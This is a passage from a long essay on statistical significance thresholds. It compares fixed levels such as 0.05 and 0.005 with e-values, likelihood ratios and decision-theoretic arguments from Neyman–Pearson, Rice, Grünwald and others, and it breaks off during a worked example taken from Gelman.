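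A sceptical reader gains little from a strict threshold if the author picked it after seeing the data. Hemerik and Koning (2025), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, argue that a universal 5 percent level prevents this automatically, because it leaves authors no choice of threshold. They worked out what could happen if 0.05 and 0.005 both became accepted standards in the same field, for instance because journals preferred different levels. In their model, researchers report 0.005 as their threshold if the p-value is 0.005 or less, and 0.05 otherwise. The expected results for 10,000 tests of true null hypotheses are as follows.

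| p-value | Number of tests | Level the researcher names | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 or less | 50 | 0.005 | Significant |
| Between 0.005 and 0.05 | 450 | 0.05 | Significant |
| Above 0.05 | 9,500 | 0.05 | Not significant |

Every researcher who names 0.005 has a false positive, so the rate among those tests is 100 percent instead of the stated 0.5 percent. Of the 9,950 tests at 0.05, 450 are false positives, or 4.5 percent. Hemerik and Koning divide the actual rate by the stated one and average over all the tests. The result is 1.9, but it would be 1 if the stated rates were accurate. If researchers could name any level up to 5 percent and always named their own p-value, the average would be infinite.

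The total number of false positives is still 500, or 5 percent of the tests. The harm from choosing the level late depends on what readers do with the label. Suppose a foundation spends £20,000 following up any result reported as significant at 0.005 and £2,000 on any result reported as significant at 0.05. If every researcher fixed one of these levels in advance, the foundation would waste an average of £100 for each true null hypothesis tested. If they chose the level after seeing their results, it would waste an average of £190. The late choice doesn't harm a reader who takes "significant at 0.005" to mean only that the p-value was below 0.005.

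This is a better argument for a convention than the appeal to conclusions, but it requires only that the level be independent of the data. Hemerik and Koning suggest that researchers could register their level before the experiment, or use e-values, which keep the average ratio at or below 1 however late the level is chosen. A researcher who registers a level of 0.1 percent for a trial of 10,000 patients cannot adjust it to suit the results. A published formula that tied the level to the sample size would also prevent such adjustments, if researchers had to fix the sample size in advance. The advantage of a single number is that it needs no registry and readers can easily check that an author has kept to it.

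A fixed threshold also leaves authors other ways to influence the result. They can choose the sample size, which affects the miss rate. They can also try several outcomes or subgroups and report only the one that reached significance, which raises the real false-positive rate above the stated 5 percent.

The argument for a shared standard is that a field does better overall if everyone uses one threshold, even in studies it does not suit, because the gain in trust outweighs the harm from a poor balance between false positives and false negatives. A town can defend a single speed limit in the same way, without working out the best speed for each street. Individual researchers then do not need a utility function for every study. But the argument is still about consequences, so somebody has to judge the threshold's benefits and harms to choose the number.

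### The difficulty of stating costs and prior probabilities

Pearson wrote in 1962 that he and Neyman had always known that inferences must use prior information and decisions must account for utilities. They left both out of their mathematics because it was "so rarely possible to give sure numerical values" to them. He suspected that he might give widely different prior probabilities for the same question on different occasions if he forgot his earlier answers.

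His example came from L. J. Savage, a leading advocate of subjective probability. King Hiero suspects his goldsmiths of adulterating his crown with lead or silver, and Archimedes tests it by measuring its density. On Archimedes' scale, pure gold is 0 and four weighings give a standard error of 0.25. The king will hang the goldsmiths only if the odds of guilt are at least 10 to 1. For one plausible set of prior beliefs, he should hang them if the measurement is above 0.61, which corresponds to a significance level of 1.5 percent. For another, the cutoff is 0.85, and the level is 0.07 percent.

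Pearson's king does not trust any prior distribution enough to hang people based on it, and he doubts that a value function would survive scrutiny. He asks instead how often a rule would hang innocent men and how often it would release guilty ones. Archimedes proposes 25 weighings and a cutoff of 0.25, which give a risk of about 1 percent both of hanging innocent men and of releasing men whose crown has a true value of 0.5. The king calls these figures "somewhat arbitrary" but accepts them as reasonable.

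Pearson was right that people often find error risks easier to discuss than utilities. But the king's rule still implies a view about costs. Its cutoff is halfway between 0 and 0.5, where a measurement is equally probable under both hypotheses, so if the king suspects only lead, the weighted cost ratio k is 1. If he thought guilt and innocence equally probable, his rule would imply that hanging an innocent man is no worse than releasing a guilty one. If he thought guilt four times as probable as innocence, it would imply that hanging an innocent man is four times as bad. Once Archimedes pointed this out, the king might well want a different rule, and he would need only a rough idea of the costs to decide that.

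The story also gives little support to a fixed threshold. The king chose a risk of 1 percent for this case after considering how much adulteration was seriously criminal, and he needed 21 extra weighings to achieve it. If the losses from each kind of error are hard to state, authors should estimate them roughly or choose both error rates directly. A stronger worry is that authors might invent whatever losses would make their results significant. Readers could guard against that by insisting that authors commit to the losses in advance, just as they could with the significance level.

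### Whether to fix 5 percent or 0.5 percent

People who want a common threshold disagree about what it should be. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), a proposal with 72 signatories, recommended lowering the default from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and calling results between the two levels "suggestive". Benjamin and colleagues admitted that any threshold is arbitrary, but thought that readers within a discipline benefit from a "consistent benchmark".

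Their main argument uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They compared the point null with various alternatives in which the effect could go either way. Among alternatives that treat both directions alike, the one most favourable to a real effect puts half its probability on the observed effect and half on an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. The Bayes factor in favour of this alternative is about half of e^(z²/2), or 3.4 for a p-value of 0.05 and 26 for a p-value of 0.005. With other reasonable alternatives, it can be as low as 2.5 for a p-value of 0.05 and 14 for a p-value of 0.005.

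Benjamin and colleagues cited prediction markets and replication studies suggesting that the odds of a real effect in a psychology experiment may be only 1 to 10 before it is run. A p-value of 0.05 would then leave the odds at about 3 to 1 in favour of the null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.005 would make them at most 2.6 to 1 in favour of an effect, which is still not conclusive.

They also reported that 50 percent of psychology findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24 percent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85 and 44 percent. The samples were small, with 93 psychology studies and 16 economics studies, and the results show only that findings with lower p-values replicate more often. A comparison at 0.01 or 0.001 might have shown the same pattern, so this evidence does not favor 0.005 over other thresholds.

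Mayo objected that the Bayes factor argument assumes what users of significance tests dispute. It puts a lump of prior probability on an effect of exactly zero and compares zero with a distant value, ignoring everything in between. A researcher who observes a z-value of 2.8 would not claim that the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. Even the claim that it exceeds 2.7 passes with a severity of only 54 percent. This is a good reply to the suggestion that a p-value must agree with a Bayes factor. But a field in which most tested effects are close to zero will produce many false alarms at the 5 percent level, however its researchers interpret p-values.

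Benjamin and colleagues calculated that the stricter level would also require samples about 70 percent larger to keep 80 percent power. In the blood-pressure example with a true effect of 2 mmHg, a two-sided test would need 333 patients instead of 196. With only 196, its power would drop from 80 to 50 percent.

Nicholas Coles, then a doctoral student in social psychology, compared the two levels with an expected-utility calculation in a guest post on Lakens's blog. He weighted a false positive at 9 and a miss at 7, multiplied each weight by its error rate and added the results. With power held at 80 percent, the expected loss is 1.85 at the 0.05 level and 1.445 at the 0.005 level, so the stricter level is better. Coles noted that a stricter level always wins this comparison. His formula leaves out the burden of recruiting the extra participants needed to keep power at 80 percent.

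With the sample size held constant, which level is better depends on the study. For a comparison of two groups whose means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, Coles found 0.05 better until each group has about 930 members. For a medium-sized effect, 0.05 is better until each group has about 160. Often neither level is close to the best one. With the small effect, the best level under his costs is 18 percent for 100 people per group and 14 percent for 200. He concluded that researchers should justify their own level.

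A commenter on the post noticed that the formula lacks prior probabilities, which amounts to assuming even odds. If the odds of a real effect are instead 1 to 10, the best significance levels in the two small-effect examples fall from 18 and 14 percent to about 0.3 and 0.9 percent. The 0.005 level is then better than 0.05 at every sample size. Moving to 0.005 saves 0.045 × 9 × 10, or about 4 units of cost, while the miss rate rises by at most 33 percentage points, which adds at most 2.3 units. With these costs, sample size affects the choice between the two levels only if the odds against a real effect are below about 6 to 1.

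A fair comparison of the levels at constant power must also count participants. Suppose a field has enough participants for 1,100 studies at the 0.05 level with 80 percent power, and 100 of the effects it tests are real. It will make about 80 true discoveries and 50 false ones. At the 0.005 level with the same power, the same number of participants is enough for only about 650 studies, which will produce about 47 true discoveries and 3 false ones. The field gives up 33 true discoveries to avoid 47 false ones. This is worthwhile if a false discovery does at least 70 percent as much harm as a true one does good.

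Benjamin and colleagues believed the gains would "far outweigh losses", partly because researchers would no longer waste resources following up false findings. They may be right about psychology, but this is a judgment about gains and losses across a whole field. They agreed that the right threshold depends on the prior odds and the relative losses from the two types of error, and limited their proposal to disciplines with broadly similar prior odds. Coles conceded that a single criterion might have practical benefits. He thought a field that wanted one should choose it by specifying its typical effect size, sample size and study design, and the average loss from each type of error.

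## The case for reporting evidence and leaving the threshold to the decision-maker

Coles wanted researchers to justify their own significance level, and Benjamin and colleagues wanted to set one for whole disciplines. Other writers would leave thresholds out of research reports altogether. They think a study should report how strong its evidence is, and anyone who wants to act on it should decide whether that is strong enough, given what they stand to lose. This only makes sense if evidence can be separated from decisions, a claim philosophers of science were already disputing in the 1950s.

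### Whether scientists have to accept hypotheses

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought that anyone who chooses a significance level makes this kind of judgment. He was unimpressed by the usual reasons for saying that science involves values, such as that scientists choose which problems to study and have human biases. An opponent could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that bias is a failure to do it properly, whereas accepting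 or rejecting hypotheses is part of the scientific method.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires judging how serious an error would be, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. In his example, tests on a sample suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the probability that the batch is contaminated is 1 in 10,000, and that the vet would tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000 but the physician only 1 in a million. The scientist would give the physician bad advice by accepting the hypothesis that the batch is safe, and would give the vet bad advice by rejecting it, as the strictest standard would require. The scientist can serve both by telling them the probability. Jeffrey thought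 the problem was worse for scientific laws, because people use them in so many different decisions.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He replied that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, and so still has to make a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He seems right about the logic, since someone can be 90 percent confident of rain without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. But Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, which needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without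 attaching a probability to them.

Publishing a probability is also an action, even if holding one is not. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. In statistics, the difficulty is deciding whether to rely on the model. For example, anyone who reports a p-value for the blood-pressure trial has assumed that one patient's change does not affect another's, and has decided that this assumption is safe enough to publish on.

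Value judgments can enter even earlier. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that researchers face them when choosing methods and when characterising and interpreting data. Suppose a pathologist cannot tell whether a slide of rat liver shows a tumour. Counting such slides as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than leaving them out does. A defender of Jeffrey could say the pathologist should report the doubtful slides separately and let each user decide how to count them. That would work for one such choice, but a study with twenty of them, each with two options, would have over a million versions, so in practice the researchers have to make most of these choices themselves.

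Rudner and Douglas are right that a report without a threshold still contains value judgments. But Jeffrey's example shows that scientists don't have to choose a threshold for everyone who will use their results, and that often no single threshold would suit all those users.

### P-values without a cutoff

The smallest change would be to keep p-values and drop the cutoff, as Amrhein et al. (2017) propose in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*. The title is a joke about researchers who treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. Amrhein et al. recommend that researchers report the estimated effect, an interval of plausible values around it and the exact p-value, avoid the word "significant", and discuss how strong the evidence is and how much the effect matters in practice.

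One of their arguments is that verdicts of significance are unstable. If an effect is real and two studies each have 80 percent power, there is a 32 percent chance that one will be significant and the other won't. Readers will then think the studies conflict. The p-values also vary a lot. Amrhein et al. cite a calculation that a repeat of a study with a p-value of 0.05 has an 80 percent chance of producing one between 0.00008 and 0.44.

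They also argue that selecting significant results exaggerates effects. Suppose the blood-pressure drug lowers the mean by 1 mmHg and many teams test it on 100 patients each. Only teams that observe a fall of at least 1.96 mmHg can report that the drug works, and their average estimate is about 2.5 mmHg. If journals print only those studies, readers will think the drug is two and a half times as effective as it is. Lowering the significance level to 0.005 would raise the average published estimate to about 3.2 mmHg. Selecting results by any other measure of evidence causes the same kind of bias.

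However, removing the cutoff does not solve the problem of sample size. The same p-value of 0.012 favours an effect of 2 mmHg over no effect by 20 to 1 in a trial of 100 patients, but favours no effect by about 160,000 to 1 in a trial of 1,600. Amrhein et al. recognise that a large sample calls for a smaller p-value but give no rule for how much smaller, so readers have to rely on the estimate and its interval.

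They also blur the distinction between evidence and decisions when they write that a p-value of 0.1 or more may be strong enough evidence if describing the evidence for an important effect as weak would have serious consequences. But serious consequences only change how much evidence someone needs before acting. If authors describe the same data as stronger when more is at stake, readers cannot tell what the study found.

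In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) focus on journals, where they object that a result usually has to pass the 0.05 threshold before anyone considers the earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data or the real-world costs and benefits. They would treat the p-value as just one of these factors. They also doubt that the p-value is a good measure of evidence even without a cutoff, because it usually measures how compatible the data are with an effect of exactly zero and no systematic error, which they find implausible in medicine and the social sciences.

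In criticizing the 0.005 proposal, they show how a threshold can make the order of studies matter. Suppose two studies of the same effect have p-values of 0.004 and 0.03. If the study with 0.004 appears first, it counts as a discovery and the other confirms it at the ordinary 5 percent level. If the study with 0.03 appears first, there is no discovery yet to confirm, although the two studies together contain the same evidence in either order.

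It is less clear that researchers would behave better without thresholds. Amrhein et al. are encouraged by a survey of three psychology journals, in which 54 percent of articles from 2010 described at least one result as "marginally significant". The articles used such phrases for p-values as high as 0.18. Amrhein et al. think this shows that researchers are ready to treat evidence as a matter of degree, but it could equally show that researchers bend the rules in favour of their own findings.

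*Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* (2018) also objects that a single level ignores how the two errors differ in importance. But it argues that letting researchers choose their own levels would leave selective publication and exaggerated effects in place, and concludes that they should give up significance testing. This follows only if giving it up would cause fewer problems. Selective publication could continue after that change too, and Amrhein et al. concede that people who want to publish only small p-values will probably keep doing so.

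### Likelihoods and the experimenter's intentions

Another proposal is to report likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, on the grounds that p-values depend on what the experimenter intended to do. Suppose someone flips a coin and gets five tails and then a head. If they had planned to flip it six times, the probability of at least five tails from a fair coin is 11 percent. If they had planned to continue until the first head, the probability of at least five tails before it is 3 percent. The flips are the same, but at the 5 percent level the result is significant only under the second plan.

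The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. A coin that lands tails 80 percent of the time produces this sequence with probability 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or 6.6 percent, and a fair coin produces it with probability 1.6 percent. The data therefore favour the biased coin by about 4 to 1. Yudkowsky concluded that papers should report likelihood ratios for the popular hypotheses, and above all publish their raw data so that readers can calculate the rest. (Oddly, his remedies also include a new common threshold, a p-value below 0.0001.)

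Defenders of p-values can fairly reply that the experimenter's plan affects how often an experiment will mislead people. In Yudkowsky's own simulation, he flipped a fair coin up to 500 times per run and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, which happened in 30 percent of the runs. A reader who cares about false positives needs to know about such a plan. But when he stopped only at a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a coin with a 55 percent bias, the false-positive rate was 3.2 percent, and at 100 to 1 it was 0.3 percent. So likelihood ratios gave better protection here, even judged by error rates.

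Likelihoods are objective, as Yudkowsky called them, only for hypotheses that give the data a definite probability. The same six flips favour a coin that lands tails 80 percent of the time over a fair coin by 4 to 1, but favour one that lands tails 55 percent of the time by only 1.4 to 1. The claim that the coin is biased by some unknown amount has no likelihood until someone decides how much weight to give each possible bias. Authors can leave that decision to readers by reporting the likelihood for many different biases.

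### E-values

E-values generalise likelihood ratios, and explain why Yudkowsky's second stopping rule gave so few false positives. Researchers calculate an e-value from the data with a formula they choose beforehand. It is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, it averages at most 1 over many repetitions of the study. An e-value is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that do not favour the gambler if the null is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null.

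The likelihood ratio for the coin is an e-value. Its average for a fair coin is the sum, over all possible sequences, of the ratio multiplied by the fair coin's probability of producing that sequence. The fair coin's probability cancels in each term, leaving the biased coin's probability of the same sequence. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average is exactly 1.

A large e-value is improbable if the null hypothesis is true, because e-values then average at most 1 and are never negative. If there were a 6 percent chance of an e-value of 20 or more, those cases alone would contribute at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 to the average, and the other cases could not bring it back down to 1. The same reasoning rules out any chance above 5 percent. In general, the chance of an e-value of at least *c* is at most 1/*c*, a result called Markov's inequality. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis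 whenever the e-value is at least 20 will therefore have a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent.

When the null hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio for an exact alternative against an exact null averages at most 1, even if the experimenter uses the data to decide when to stop. This is why Yudkowsky's false-positive rates stayed below 5 percent when he stopped at 20 to 1, and below 1 percent when he stopped at 100 to 1.

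E-values also help people who learn what is at stake only after seeing the results. The statistician Peter Grünwald gives the example of a vaccine trial in a pandemic, where officials plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the trial rejects the null hypothesis. The p-value turns out to be tiny and the virus is spreading faster than expected, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40, which would be a worse mistake if the vaccine did not work well enough.

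Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows that the officials' average loss can exceed their limit if they choose the most drastic action for which the p-value times the potential loss stays within that limit. Suppose the losses from three possible actions would be 20, 100 and 500 times the limit if the null hypothesis were true. The officials would take the most drastic action whenever the p-value was at most 1/500. When the null hypothesis is true, that action alone would produce an average loss of 500 × 1/500, or the whole limit. The two milder actions would each add 0.8 times the limit, for a total of 2.6. With more options, the average loss can grow without bound. A similar problem arises when several significance thresholds coexist in a field.

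Grünwald's solution is to take an action only if the loss it would cause under the null hypothesis is at most the e-value times the limit. Since the e-value averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, the average loss is then at most the limit. This is true even if someone proposed the available actions because of the data.

### Two users of the same trial

Suppose researchers test the blood-pressure drug on 100 patients. They decide in advance to use the likelihood ratio for a fall of 2 mmHg against no effect as their e-value. This ratio is e^(2z − 2), where z is the z-value. They observe an average fall of 2.8 mmHg, so z is 2.8 and the e-value is about 37.

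A clinic is considering the drug for its patients, and a manufacturer is considering building a factory to make it. Each has a limit on the average loss it will accept if the drug does nothing. Each divides its potential loss by that limit to get the e-value it needs.

| User | Loss if the drug does nothing | Limit on the average loss | E-value needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | £20,000 | £1,000 | 20 | Use the drug |
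| Manufacturer | £5 million | £50,000 | 100 | Do not build |
| Manufacturer ten years later, with a cheaper process | £1.5 million | £50,000 | 30 | Build |

Neither user has to persuade the researchers to adopt its threshold, and the manufacturer can reuse the old result when its costs change. It could not do this if the paper had reported only that the drug was significant at the 5 percent level. Grünwald points out that an ordinary 5 percent test is equivalent to an e-value of 20 when the result is significant and 0 when it isn't. Such a test can therefore never justify an action that requires an e-value of 30 or 100.

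The flexibility requires stronger evidence. If the manufacturer had fixed its stakes before the trial, it could have used an ordinary one-sided test at the 1 percent level and built the factory if the z-value reached 2.33. To get an e-value of 100, it needs a z-value of 3.30. If the drug really lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg, the chance of reaching the threshold falls from 37 to 10 percent. In one of Grünwald's examples, 95 percent intervals from e-values are about 1.4 times as wide as ordinary ones, so a study would need nearly twice as many patients to make them equally narrow. He considers this trade-off worthwhile, but someone whose stakes cannot depend on the data has little reason to accept it.

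An e-value also depends on which effect sizes the researchers chose to look for. Suppose they use the likelihood ratio for 2 mmHg in a trial of 1,600 patients, and the true effect is 0.5 mmHg. A typical result would have an e-value of about one ten-millionth, although the drug does have an effect. Researchers who want to detect smaller effects can average the likelihood ratios for several effect sizes, but they need to choose the weights before seeing the data.

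The guarantee does not mean that at most 1 percent of results with an e-value of 100 are false positives, because that share depends on how often the null hypothesis is true. It also leaves out what the manufacturer would gain if the drug works. Suppose the manufacturer put the odds that the drug works at 1 to 10 before the trial. After the trial, if it considers only the two possible effects, it should put them at 3.7 to 1 in favour. If a factory making an effective drug would earn £20 million, building it has an expected profit of more than £14 million even if the possible loss is £5 million, but under the e-value rule the manufacturer would not build.

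The manufacturer can change that answer by choosing a different limit. Grünwald suggests the limit could be the cost of doing nothing when action was needed. For this manufacturer, that is the £20 million it would forgo, so it would need an e-value of only 0.25. The method leaves this choice to the user, who must still judge how bad each outcome would be. A manufacturer willing to state its utilities and prior probabilities can use the likelihood ratio directly and build if that ratio exceeds the weighted cost ratio *k*, which is 2.5 here.

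### Which e-value to report

Many different e-values can be computed from the same data. Grünwald proved that every admissible rule uses one of them, among rules that keep the average loss within the limit whatever the stakes turn out to be. A rule is admissible if no other rule with the same protection is sometimes better and never worse. Any rule with this protection yields an e-value, which is the largest loss the rule could cause for the given data, over all the possible stakes, divided by the limit. This ratio is an e-value because it is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

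Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, studied which e-values to use when the only options are to reject or not to reject. They used a different definition of admissibility, based on the expected loss from misses. If the stakes can depend on the data in any way, almost any e-value that averages exactly 1 under the null hypothesis gives an admissible test, so the definition rules out too few e-values to help anyone choose.

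They then kept the full protection against false positives but compared misses only for stakes that do not depend on the data. Under this definition, an admissible test must reject at least as readily when the likelihood ratio is higher. If only one set of stakes is possible and the data are continuous, the best test is Neyman and Pearson's. When any stakes are possible, the likelihood ratio is also admissible, so a study can report it and let later users reject at whatever level suits them. These classifications apply to one exact null hypothesis and one exact alternative. Chugg and colleagues leave open how far the classifications extend to hypotheses that cover a range of effects, which are more common in practice. Grünwald adds that nobody has yet developed good e-values for many standard problems, including some widely used kinds of regression.

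### When someone has to say yes or no

An obvious objection is that somebody still has to decide. Journals must choose which papers to print, regulators must approve or refuse drugs, and readers must decide what to believe.

For journals, McShane and colleagues reply that editors already decide paper by paper, using many considerations without numerical cutoffs. They themselves would happily publish a result with a p-value of 0.2 if it bears on an interesting question and the authors interpret it accurately. Yudkowsky suggested that journals accept papers before the experiment is run, so that the result can't affect the decision. Either policy lets a journal limit how much it prints without a significance threshold, though editors would still have to judge which questions are worth the space.

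Regulators and businesses need a cutoff for action, but it doesn't have to be a p-value. McShane and colleagues describe a firm that sends an expensive offer only to customers from whom it expects a profit. A regulator also has a good reason to publish its threshold in advance, because companies design their trials with its rules in mind and would argue over any standard it set case by case. But the regulator can base that threshold on its own responsibilities, and the physiologists whose papers it reads don't have to use the same one.

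The objection is most serious for ordinary readers. A scientist who skims forty abstracts cannot do a decision analysis for each, and often wants to know only which findings to accept. If authors stop giving verdicts, many readers will probably supply their own by checking whether the p-value is below 0.05. McShane and colleagues cite studies in which researchers in several fields, and even statisticians, focused on whether a p-value was below 0.05 and neglected its size.

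Authors could help these readers by giving a verdict at a stated level alongside the estimate and the likelihoods, much as Lehmann recommended reporting a p-value and a verdict together. Readers with no particular decision in mind could use the verdict as a rough guide, while the clinic and the manufacturer could ignore it and apply their own thresholds.

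## Which utility functions make a fixed threshold the best choice

Someone who knows how bad each error would be can work out the best cutoff, and in the blood-pressure trial that cutoff changed with the sample size. Some critics go further and say that no utility function makes a fixed threshold the best choice. *Ken Rice presents a unifying approach to statistical inference and hypothesis testing*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes an earlier comment there that a decision based on statistical significance "does not correspond to any utility function". Kenneth Rice, a biostatistician, wrote in to point out that he had already published a counterexample.

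### Publishing an estimate or saying nothing

*A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher's Approach to Testing* (Rice, 2010) builds a decision problem around Fisher's view that a non-significant result allows no conclusion. The researcher can publish an estimate of the effect or say nothing, and saying nothing does not mean claiming that the effect is zero. Geneticists who screen very many locations in the genome already work this way, following up the striking results and making no comment on the rest.

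Saying nothing costs the squared distance between the true effect and the null value. Silence about a drug that barely works does little harm, while silence about a very good one does a lot. Publishing costs γ (gamma) times the squared error of the published estimate. (Rice defines γ the other way up, as the reciprocal of this number, which makes no difference to the result.)

After seeing the data, the researcher still has some uncertainty about the true effect. Call the mean of this posterior distribution m and its variance v. The best estimate to publish is m, and its expected squared error is v, so publishing has an expected cost of γv. The expected cost of silence is v + (m − null)², because the average squared distance from a fixed point is the variance plus the squared distance from that point to the mean. Publishing is therefore the cheaper option when

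(m − null)²/v > γ − 1

Unless the researcher had strong beliefs beforehand, m is close to the ordinary estimate and √v is close to the standard error, so the left-hand side is the square of the z-value. If γ is 4.84, the right-hand side is 3.84, or 1.96². The researcher should then publish exactly when a two-sided test is significant at the 5 percent level, whatever the sample size.

Failing to report a true effect of √γ mmHg is as bad as publishing an estimate that is wrong by 1 mmHg. With γ at 4.84, that effect is 2.2 mmHg. The 0.5 percent level would suit someone who put it at 3.0 mmHg. In one of Rice's illustrations, missing an effect of 3 is as bad as misstating an effect by 2. That researcher should use a z-value threshold of 1.12 for publishing, which is a significance level of about 26 percent.

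The significance threshold doesn't depend on sample size because the expected loss from publishing falls as the standard error shrinks. With 100 patients, that loss is 4.84, and the estimate must reach 1.96 mmHg before not publishing has a higher expected loss. With 10,000 patients, the expected loss from publishing is 0.0484, and an estimate of 0.196 mmHg is enough. The researcher publishes a trivial effect because the expected loss from reporting it accurately is almost zero. The significance threshold also stays fixed, with a different γ, if both losses are proportional to the distance itself or to any other power of it. Rice thinks it highly plausible that something similar holds for whole classes of bowl-shaped loss functions.

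The match with significance tests can fail in small samples. A commenter on the blog post described a counting experiment in which background noise had about a one in a million chance of producing a single event, and one event occurred, giving a p-value of about one in a million. But if the researcher started with a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the posterior mean and variance of the event rate are both 2, so m²/v is 2 and the researcher should stay silent under Rice's rule. Rice accepted the calculation. One event gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate, and his loss function penalises imprecision. He suggested that someone who wants to know only whether the source exists has a different loss function. The match also fails, even in large samples, if the researcher puts a lump of prior probability on the null value.

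Rice thought γ could differ between studies. A study may be small because its funders would be interested only in a large effect, which calls for a high γ and a strict threshold. If a study is large because people are eager to know the answer, γ should be lower. Larger studies would then have more lenient thresholds, the opposite of what most critics of the 5 percent level recommend.

### A fixed cost for each report

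A published result has costs that do not shrink with the standard error. Editors and readers spend time on it, and doctors may change what they prescribe. Suppose each report costs a fixed amount K in addition to the cost of any inaccuracy. Publishing then costs γv + K, and since v is about σ²/n, the rule becomes

z² > γ − 1 + nK/σ²

Let K be 0.01σ², or 1 in the blood-pressure example. That equals the cost of silence about a true fall of 1 mmHg.

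| Sample size | Cutoff without a fixed cost | In mmHg | Cutoff with the fixed cost | In mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | z = 1.96 | 1.96 | z = 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 400 | z = 1.96 | 0.98 | z = 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | z = 1.96 | 0.196 | z = 10.2 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | z = 1.96 | 0.0196 | z = 100 | 1.00 |

With the fixed cost, as the sample grows, the cutoff measured in standard errors increases without limit, while the cutoff measured in mmHg approaches 1. A fall of less than 1 mmHg is not worth reporting even if the researcher knows its size exactly.

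Rice's counterexample is correct but fragile. A fixed threshold can be the best choice when the loss function does not single out any particular effect size, but K does single one out. How much this matters depends on the kind of report. In a large genetic screen, one more line in a table adds very little loss. If K were 0.0001σ², the cutoff would still be only 2.2 with 10,000 observations. The fixed loss is much larger for a clinical trial that may change what doctors prescribe.

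### Claims about direction only

Rice later worked with a loss function that ignores the size of the effect. *Three-Decision Methods* (Rice and Krakauer, 2023) treats a test as a choice between saying that the effect is positive, saying that it is negative, and making no claim. Tukey called this a "sensible formulation" of significance tests. The researcher never concludes that the effect is exactly zero, a possibility that Rice and Krakauer assume is implausible.

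Suppose a correct claim has a loss of 0, a claim in the wrong direction has a loss of 1, and making no claim has a loss of α/2. After seeing the data, the researcher thinks the effect is probably positive but gives a probability of q to its being negative. Claiming that the effect is positive has an expected loss of q, so the researcher should do so only if q is below α/2. If the researcher began with a flat prior, q is half the two-sided p-value, so the rule is to make a claim when the p-value is below α.

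The 5 percent level is therefore right for someone who thinks a claim in the wrong direction is 40 times as bad as making no claim, and the 0.5 percent level is right for someone who thinks it is 400 times as bad. More data change q but not these ratios, so the threshold stays the same.

This is consistent with the absurd losses that the 5 percent level implied for a trial of 1,600 patients, because that calculation allowed only two possible effects, zero and 2 mmHg. The just-significant fall of 0.41 mmHg is still fair evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure by some amount, which is enough for a researcher who cares only about direction.

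The same loss function can be used to interpret power. With α at 5 percent, a researcher who ignored the data and never made a claim would always lose 0.025. Rice and Krakauer report that a 5 percent test has a higher expected loss than this when its power is below 12 percent, because too many of its few claims are in the wrong direction. In the trial of 100 patients, that happens for true effects smaller than about 0.8 mmHg. With 80 percent power, the expected loss is about 0.2 × 0.025, or 0.005, a fifth of the loss from never making a claim. Rice and Krakauer suggest that a fivefold improvement might make a study worthwhile. That would partly justify the customary 80 percent, although the theory doesn't single out a factor of five.

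The utility function's weak point is that it gives every correct claim the same value. In a comment on the blog post, Rice himself said that effect size should matter to some extent, because missing a modest improvement over a sugar pill is not as bad as missing the next penicillin.

### Buying an innovation at a known price

Lakens suggested that any yes-or-no decision based on data rests on a critical value, which he could convert into a p-value. Gelman answered in 2024 with an example in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*. A company can adopt an innovation for $10,000. Before running an experiment, it thinks the benefit is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of $100,000. These sums are small for the company, so it wants to maximize expected profit.

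The experiment gives an estimate of the benefit with a standard error of s. The company should not take the estimate at face value, because its prior belief was centred on zero. The posterior mean is the estimate divided by 1 + s²/100,000², and the company should adopt the innovation if this exceeds the price. The estimate therefore has to exceed

10,000 × (1 + s²/100,000²)

A conventional test asks instead how many standard errors the estimate is from zero benefit.

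| Standard error | Estimate needed | z-value against zero benefit | One-sided significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $12,500 | 0.25 | 40 percent |
| $10,000 | $10,100 | 1.01 | 16 percent |
| $1,000 | $10,001 | 10 | About 10⁻²³ |

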